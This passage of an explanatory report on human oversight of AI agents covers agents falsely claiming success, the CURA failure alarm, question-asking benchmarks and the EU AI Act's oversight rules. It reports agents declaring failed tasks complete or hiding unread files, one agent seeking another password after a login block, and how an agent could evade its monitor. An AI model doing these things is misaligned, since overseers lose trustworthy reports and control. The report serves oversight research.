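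METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. But developers timed their own work, so the figures may leave out the hours their colleagues spent reviewing it.

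Studies of output are more favourable. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each adopter's pull requests by about 46%. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) found that engineers completed more pull requests in weeks when they used Microsoft's assistant more heavily, after accounting for hours spent coding. Like the 25% gain that Anthropic reports for auto mode, these results count pull requests without subtracting the time spent on review or later repairs. In the survey for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of participants thought they spent less time on development overall, although their work had shifted towards verification.

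In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of this research, Wittig (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. Wittig concludes that AI assistants can help but that the evidence supports no simple answer across settings. The assistants now seem likely to save time for the person who writes the code, at least on suitable tasks, but it is much less certain that they save time for the whole team.

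*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes, because developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on it and fewer defects remain for a person to find as AI reviewers improve. That reasoning follows the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, and it may be right for low-risk changes. But the paper also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, while the permission-checking models tested in November gave different verdicts on the same actions. An AI reviewer can also miss the same defects as the agent that wrote the code, so the value of human review depends on how many of the remaining defects a person would catch.

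Part of the dispute is about who does the work. In the example above, the author gains 90 minutes and the reviewer loses 18. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". The developers they surveyed found it most helpful when their organisation gave proper time and support to review, and when authors and automatic tools checked more of the code before a colleague saw it. An author is also better placed to find a silent defect, because they know what they asked for and can test the refund before review.

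## Agents that report success when they have failed

A person who handles only the exceptions must be alerted to them, and the agent's own report is the easiest signal to use. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) compared an agent's reports with its actual results on 361 desktop tasks. The paper also introduces an alarm of the same name, which monitors how the agent works instead of relying on its report.

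### OSWorld and its scores

The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates an Ubuntu desktop with programs such as a browser, an office suite and an image editor. In one task, the agent must brighten a picture from a presentation and save it to the desktop. A program then checks that the saved picture is brighter and is still the same picture.

Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% on OSWorld, above the human reference score of 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official table as of August 7, lists a top score of 90.2% for Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can run code as well as use the screen.

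These tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks with a median of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim that draws on receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email can change the task while the agent is working. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Among the models whose results the benchmark breaks down by task length, none completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

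Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for complete tasks and 77.9% with partial credit, although Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, also with partial credit. The gap between complete and partial scores matters for supervision because an agent that has done most of a task can easily look as if it has finished.

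### How the failed runs ended

Kumar and colleagues built an agent that uses Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus model in three roles. A gatekeeper checks whether the task is possible, a planner sets milestones, and an executor carries out the work in up to 100 steps. The agent fully solved 290 of the 361 tasks.

In 64 of the 71 failed runs, the executor declared the task done. Six other runs reached the step limit, and the model provider's content filter stopped one. The executor had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

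The agents' claims of success were almost useless for telling good runs from bad ones. Of 331 claims, 267 (80.7%) were true, barely above the 80.3% success rate for all runs. Run length was more informative. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for claims made after more than 50 steps.

The executor had often noticed trouble during the run. Its reasoning included phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%), compared with 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%). In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported success. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

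The executor's instructions partly explain why it never declared failure. They told it to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible, but later limited this to unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and told it not to second-guess the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the executor recognised this but deferred to the gatekeeper.

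An executor that was merely stuck therefore had no clearly permitted way to declare failure. It could still have mentioned the problem in its final report, but in 61 of the 64 false claims it acknowledged no obstacle. This omission is stronger evidence of unreliable reporting than the unused command. Some of the claims may have been partly true, because runs that earned only partial credit counted as failures.

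A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, though 118 of its 214 success claims were false. Kumar and colleagues suggest that greater capability stopped the stronger agent from reporting trouble. However, the two agents also differ in model, design and instructions, so the comparison can't show that capability was the cause.

### False reports from other agents

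Other tests have found the same problem with different models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. In runs with such claims, agents were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

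An agent can also report success because it relied on a false confirmation. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those runs had also failed. The researchers designed these tasks to cause failures, so the rates are much higher than people should expect in ordinary use.

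Coding agents' false reports most often overstate what the work achieves. These overstatements made up 235, or 69.3%, of the claims that *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified as unfaithful. In one case, an agent had to add the same indexes to new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code did not add the indexes to some tables.

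As agents improve, they fail less often, but their remaining failures do not necessarily become easier to notice. According to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents now score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They lose most of their points by misreading values on the screen, and usually still report the work as done.

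### How the alarm adds up evidence

CURA runs outside the agent and makes no AI model calls of its own to judge the work. At each step, it combines six measurements into a risk score, *S*:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles";
- how much text the agent produces;
- how unusual the step's duration, reasoning length, amount of text and effect on the screen are for that type of action;
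- how much the next screen differs from what a successful run would normally show;
- how the agent's visits are spread across different screens;
- how long the agent has gone without reaching a new screen.

CURA compares each measurement with its normal level and spread in successful runs, then adds the results. One odd step means little, so the alarm depends on a running total, *W*, which starts at zero:

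$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

Suppose the alarm threshold is 2.5 and the first five risk scores are 0.2, 1.1, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.3:

| Step | Risk score *S* | Calculation | Running total *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.9 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 2.7, so the alarm sounds |

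Four fairly high scores in a row were enough to trigger the alarm, though no single score came near 2.5. If the agent had recovered after step 4 and its scores had dropped to zero, the total would have returned to zero within four steps. Because the total can't go below zero, a long easy stretch at the start doesn't delay the alarm when trouble begins later.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

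The person deploying CURA first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 10%. CURA learns what normal work looks like from one group of successful runs and uses a second group to set the alarm threshold. It starts with a threshold so high that almost no successful run would cross it, then lowers it in stages for as long as the data show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. If the second group has 100 runs, for example, no more than four can set off the alarm.

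Only successful runs can produce false alarms, so a sample of successful runs is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. The miss rate depends on what failed runs look like, and the calculation doesn't include any. If every failed run were short and looked normal, the threshold would still meet its false-alarm guarantee but detect none of the failures.

The guarantee also depends on future successful runs resembling the old ones. When Kumar and colleagues used a stronger model as the planner, the false-alarm rate tripled, so a company would have to reset the threshold after such a change. It would also have to know which past runs had really succeeded. OSWorld has a program that checks this, but an office would often need a person to check, since the agent's own claims aren't reliable enough.

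### What the alarm caught and missed

This table shows the results for three permitted false-alarm rates. The last column follows from the number of alarms on successful and failed runs:

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures flagged | Median warning before the run ended | Share of alarms that were real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 74% |
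| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 61% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 48% |

At the middle setting, CURA flagged 30 of the 71 failures and 19 of the 290 successes. Of the 312 runs without an alarm, 87% had succeeded, compared with 80% of all runs. The absence of an alarm is somewhat reassuring, but about one in eight of those runs had failed. When Kumar and colleagues tested the middle setting on successful runs not used to set it up, the results were similar, with 41% of failures flagged and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

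After a run has ended, the number of tokens (pieces of text) the agent produced predicts failure nearly as well as CURA's overall risk score. For a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the risk score ranks the failed run as riskier 82.8% of the time and the token count does so 80.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

CURA's advantage is larger while the agent is still working. At the middle setting, it flagged 30 failures, compared with 24 for an alarm based only on tokens. A rule that sounded an alarm at step 40 also caught 24, with about the same false-alarm rate. A company could start with a simple step limit and find out whether catching six or so more failures justifies a more complicated system.

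CURA catches failures best when the agent struggles for a long time. At the middle setting it caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that involved several programs, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. Most of the failures it missed were quick, with little repetition and a confident claim of success at the end, so it would probably also miss an agent that confidently deletes the wrong folder in three steps.

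The alarm also can't detect a mistaken belief if the agent acts on it smoothly. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content, the same executor scored 0.99. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs, so only a check of the plan or the result could have found the error.

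Kumar and colleagues tested one agent, which was not trying to avoid the alarm. An agent with a reason to avoid it could write less, keep its runs short and leave out phrases such as "not working". They therefore recommend never training an agent against its own monitor, because this could teach it to hide signs of failure.

### Calling for help when the alarm sounds

An alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the result. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks at the loosest setting, and the alarm went off in 38 of them. Claude Opus 5 then read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screenshot. It could send the executor a short correction or make it start again with a new plan, up to twice per task. With this help, the agent completed 23 of the 70 tasks.

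As a comparison, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 write the plan for every failed task from the start, which also recovered 23 tasks. The alarm recovered as many while using the stronger model in only about half of the runs. But they note that 13 of the recoveries under each method are consistent with ordinary variation between runs, so trying again may account for more than half of the gain. They didn't test calling the stronger model at random moments, which would have shown how much the alarm's timing mattered.

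False alarms also caused some failures. Of the 290 tasks the agent had originally solved, 46 had set off the alarm, and eight of those failed when Kumar and colleagues reran them with the stronger model available. The net gain was therefore 15 tasks, which raised the overall success rate from 80.3% to 84.5%. Stopping every flagged run instead, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, would have saved 28% of the tokens but cut the success rate to 72.3%.

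The overseer in this experiment was a model, so nobody knows how much a human overseer would gain from the same alarms. For a rough estimate, suppose a person spends five minutes on each run they review and recognises half of the real failures. Reviewing the 49 alarms at the middle setting would take about four hours and reveal 15 failures. Reviewing all 361 runs would take 30 hours and reveal about 35. With the alarms, the person would find about three times as many failures per hour but fewer than half as many in total.

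The person might also do worse than this estimate assumes, because they would have to understand a half-finished run quickly, and people often miss errors even in finished work. But a person may know things that no model can find on the computer, such as which of two similar reports the user meant. The agent could get that information earlier by asking.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Claude Code often stops to ask questions, but how often an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks about the right things. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or guessing. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor-racing data didn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions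 about a real gap.

With all the information supplied at the start, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it, they solved only 4% to 24%. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, much like the executor in the CURA study.

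Asking about everything is not a solution, because the person would soon face the same burden as with permission prompts. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. But if only four of those questions are useful, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is about 15%.

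Agents can't ask all their questions at the start, because some gaps only become visible during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request.

Newer models do much better. On the current leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder scores 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scores only 24% in the leaderboard's older commentary, so the test conditions have probably changed, and the April results are not directly comparable. The scores seem to count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, a more lenient standard than applies in most real work.

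Training may explain some of the improvement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and it became better at asking questions and completing tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than what to ask about in one field.

A good question can still come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. This table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts on a set of short tool-use tasks:

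| When the agent received the missing information | Unclear goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal helped most at the beginning, because every later step depended on it. Late information about inputs may even have done harm, though the groups of tasks were small. But on code repairs with a missing rule, agents succeeded 68% of the time when they learned the rule 90% of the way through, compared with 56% when they never learned it. This result is an exception to Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

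In a separate set of 300 sessions where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are old, and current ones seem to ask better questions based on newer HiL-Bench scores, but those scores don't measure when models ask.

Timing also limits an alarm like CURA, which needs several steps of visible trouble before it sounds. In a 60-step run, a warning 31 steps before the end comes almost halfway through. By then, clarifying the goal would have raised the success rate in Gulati and colleagues' test by only about four percentage points, compared with 38 near the start. So even someone who wants to be interrupted only for exceptions should settle the goal with the agent before it begins.

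## The European duty of human oversight, and whether people can meet it

The European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of some AI systems. Companies will have to design these systems so that a person can understand, overrule and stop them. They will also have to appoint people who are able to do this. The experiments on permission prompts and finished work suggest that these people will often miss serious errors. Research on older kinds of automation suggests that oversight becomes harder as the machine improves.

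### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

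Suppose a company has a computer-use agent open job applications, compare them with the requirements, and email rejections to weak candidates. The system is high-risk because it is used for recruitment. The left column lists what Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to do, and the right column gives invented examples.

| Required ability | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent misreads some scanned CVs, and notice if rejections suddenly double |
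| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong | Remember that a confident rejection can be mistaken |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a low score means "unsuitable" or "information missing" |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected candidate back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the run without leaving some applications half processed |

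The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a program that only gives advice. A recruiter can ignore a program's bad ranking, but can't take back a rejection email that an agent has already sent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. The company could hold each email for a day before sending it, so that the overseer would have time to cancel it.

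Stopping an agent also depends on how the agent responds. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, from THE Journal, reports that the company's models would have to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent following this code would have stopped at the login problem that led to the PocketOS deletion, instead of searching for another password. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and even if a model accepts every stop command, someone still has to notice when to give one.

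### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this monitoring duty as passive observation and questions whether the duty to follow instructions clearly covers setting up complex oversight.

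Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to oversee the system, but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. It does not specify whether refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would count as effective oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that such a threshold is hard to set without an agreed standard for "safe enough".

The requirement on automation bias has a similar weakness, because people can know about a bias and still give in to it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

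Requiring a person to approve every action may not solve the problem either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that having a person review everything an agent does would comply with the wording of Article 14 but undermine its aim. Even compliance with the wording is doubtful, since a person who approves everything without reading it is not overseeing the system effectively. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* describes an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision, and argues that this arrangement can protect people better than a formal approval step.

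Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Two reviewers working independently would together catch about 25% of errors if each caught 13.6%, and 75% if each caught half. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same errors.

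### When it applies, and to which agents

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

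One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that would give companies an officially recognised way to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management. The standard that covers human oversight was still in development.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the high-risk rules apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk, and calls the Commission's views on agents preliminary. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that the classification depends on what the agent does rather than how it works. An agent that manages email or writes code is subject mainly to transparency requirements, such as disclosing that it is an AI, but the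 same technology is high-risk when it screens CVs.

A general computer-use agent could do all of these jobs. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses would count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them.

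On this reading, an agent sold as able to do any office task would have to meet Article 14 from December 2027, even if a customer used it only to tidy folders. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A provider could probably avoid this result by clearly excluding recruitment, credit decisions and the other listed uses in all its materials. A customer who then used the agent to rank job applicants could take on the provider's obligations, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. Adding a human approver would not take the system out of the high-risk category because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose under the draft guidelines.

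Even under a broad interpretation, many ordinary accidents would fall outside the purpose of Article 14, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The PocketOS deletion, for example, disrupted a business and its customers. Companies still have reason to supervise agents to protect their own files, whatever the Act requires.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a capable machine is difficult, drawing mainly on industrial process control and aviation. Designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be the hardest ones. People also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

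Good automation makes a person worse at taking over from it. Someone who rarely runs the process by hand loses skill and finds it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. They also lack the detailed picture of the current situation that a person doing the work would have, so when an alarm sounds, they have to build one before they can act safely.

Bainbridge cited earlier vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Companies also expect operators to judge whether a machine is doing its job well, even though they installed the machine because it does that job better than the operators. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because they rarely get to practise.

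Later experiments support much of this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But people understood the situation less well, and performance suffered more when the automation failed.

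The harm was most likely once automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. Agents are well past that point, because they choose actions and carry them out. An agent that found three suitable flights and let the user choose would keep the user more involved but save less work.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Let *f* be the share of cases in which it fails, *g* the gain from more automation in a routine case, and *h* the extra harm in a failed one. More automation is better on average when

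$$(1-f)\,g > f\,h \qquad\text{or}\qquad f < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

Suppose more automation raises the success rate in routine cases from 90% to 98%, but lowers the chance that a person rescues a failed case from 70% to 40%. If an error in a routine case and an unrescued failure are equally harmful, *g* is 0.08 and *h* is 0.30, so more automation is better as long as it fails in less than 21% of cases. If an unrescued failure is 50 times as harmful, *h* becomes 15, and the limit falls to about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they show how a system that is good for sorting drafts could be bad for managing a live database.

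### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

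The doctors were experienced, and the study measured what they found in real patients rather than their test scores or opinions of their own skill. If lost skill caused the whole drop, they would have missed adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, so other changes, such as different patients or busier doctors, could explain some of the drop. Examinations done with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. That would be surprising if only the doctors' skill had changed, since the AI was supposed to help.

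The study also measured how well doctors found growths themselves, rather than how well they noticed the AI's errors, which is closer to supervising an agent.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that people need to supervise agents while they run, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and reviewing the output misses some errors. But users have to follow long, fast-moving records, judge each request as an expert would, and anticipate its consequences while also trying to get their own work done.

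Mitchell and colleagues argue that using an agent weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Users get fewer chances to look for evidence or work through a problem, and beginners may never learn the task well enough to spot a mistake. When the agent rarely needs help, its user loses track of what it is doing and is poorly prepared to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired users could affect the agents. Developers often train and evaluate models using users' reactions, such as whether they approve or reject an output. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it. The loop would occur only if developers treated approvals as evidence of good work without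 checking them against results.

The argument combines several kinds of decline that may need different remedies. Attention that falls during a session might recover after a break. This kind of decline may explain why refusals in Anthropic's experiment were rarer after many prompts. A person who has lost track of a run can catch up by reading a good summary. Rebuilding a lost skill takes practice, and a beginner who never had the skill needs training.

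The evidence for these declines is also uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation bias and overreliance from many fields, but much of their evidence on lasting harm concerns people using AI, such as students writing essays, rather than supervising agents. Their examples of users who struggle to stay engaged include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. They make a good case that agents could wear down their supervisors, but nobody has yet followed a group of supervisors for a year and measured how many errors they catch.

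### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the job of keeping supervisors capable. Developers could add deliberate friction at important moments. For example, the recruiter could record their own view of a candidate before seeing the agent's, so that the agent doesn't influence it. Developers could also prompt the recruiter to name the assumption an approval depends on. For less important steps, the agent could group related actions for the person to review together.

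Employers could limit long sessions, rotate people between supervising and other work, and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. They could also stop rewarding people for how much they approve, and give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

Regular practice without an agent need not reduce output much. Suppose an agent makes a worker three times as productive, and the worker spends one day in ten working without it. Average output falls from 3 times the unaided level to 2.8 times, a loss of about 7%. That is a small loss if practice keeps the worker able to catch serious errors, but nobody has established how much practice an agent's supervisor needs.

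Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether people catch them. Someone who reviews 200 requests a day, two of them with planted errors, would see 40 planted errors in 20 working days. If they caught 20, their estimated catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a supervisor who catches almost nothing. The estimate would be too high, though, if planted errors were easier to recognise than real ones. Planting errors would also make problems more common, which might keep people more alert.

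Some of these remedies conflict with each other or with what users want. Extra questions take time, and people could start clicking through them without reading. A separate overseer has less reason to approve bad work but may not know what the user meant. In the tests of ambiguous requests, that was the information approvers most often lacked. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that measuring supervisors' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance. They draw their remedies from research in several fields and haven't tested them together on people supervising agents.

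### Will people adapt, or better tools solve it?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out learning. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed silent defects nearly twice as often after seeing how their earlier work had performed. People may therefore adapt reasonably well when they find out about their mistakes. In ordinary use of agents, they often don't get that feedback, so they can't learn from the errors they miss.

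Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Several of their remedies are better tools, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display can fix an exhausting workload. The studies of review displays support their caution. In one, people using a new display were just as likely to accept a wrong answer, and were more confident when they did.

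The last objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that even a well-behaved agent will sometimes fail because users want different and conflicting things. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can replace oversight, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Their reply is strongest for tasks that depend on what a particular user wants. For a narrow task with a reliable automatic test, human oversight may add very little even now.

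### Where agents differ from older automation

A pilot or plant operator often has to take over within seconds because the aircraft or chemical process keeps going. With most software, a harness can hold a command for an hour while someone investigates, and backups can make some mistakes recoverable. Agents should therefore be easier to supervise than the systems Bainbridge described, provided the pause comes before the harmful action.

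The supervisor may also need different skills. Bainbridge's operator had to run the plant by hand when the machine failed. Someone supervising an agent can often tell it to try again, so they may only need to recognise a bad result. A shop owner can see that a refund is missing from a total without being able to write the code that calculates it. So people who can no longer do the work may still be able to check it. But recognising a mistake in code that merges overlapping classes or deletes linked folders may require much the same knowledge as writing that code.

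Other differences make agents harder to supervise. A machine that fails often sets off an alarm or visibly stops working, but an agent may fail and still report success. Pilots are trained for the limited set of things an autopilot does, whereas a computer-use agent may move from a spreadsheet to a legal form, and its user may never have had the skills to check either.

The older research therefore supports a cautious prediction that people will get worse at stepping in when a task goes wrong as they do less of the work themselves. We can't tell from this research how large the effect will be when people supervise agents, or how much pauses, backups and automatic tests can offset it.

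### From permission to a right of challenge

Oversight by the user doesn't help everyone an agent affects. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, trace a single action through seven stages, from the permission that allowed it to a way for an affected person to challenge it. One of their examples is an airline's service agent. Suppose a customer asks it to move a booking for two travellers to a cheaper flight:

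1. Permission: the airline establishes whether the customer may change the other traveller's ticket.
2. Action: the agent cancels the old seats and buys new ones.
3. Trace: a record connects the customer's request and the airline's policy to both changes.
4. Checkpoint: before cancelling anything, the agent shows the exact flights, the final price and the refund terms, and waits for approval.
5. Validation: a separate check compares the change with the airline's own records and can block it.
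6. Recovery: the airline restores the old seats or, if someone else has bought them, pays compensation.
7. Contestation: either traveller can find out what happened, challenge it and get a remedy.

A failure at one stage can make the others much less useful. If the agent asks for approval only after cancelling the old seats, a perfect record will show what went wrong, but the seats may be gone. The second traveller is in the weakest position, because they never used the agent and may not know that it changed their ticket. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier that an affected person could use to find the right record and the organisation responsible.

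The rejected job applicant in the earlier example has a similar problem. Article 14 gives the power to override the system to people who work for the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system, but contains no procedure for challenging the result. Other EU laws, including those on automated decisions about people, may give the applicant further rights.

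### What companies and researchers disclose

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, comprising 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each one described parts of this chain:

| Function | Clearly present | Partly present | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
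| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independence of validators | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Thirty documents clearly recognised that an agent could affect third parties, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was about AI design in general, not agents. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that readers can often learn what an agent did, but much less often who could have stopped it or who must repair the damage. They argue that records can replace accountability if users have to find and prove errors after it is too late to prevent them.

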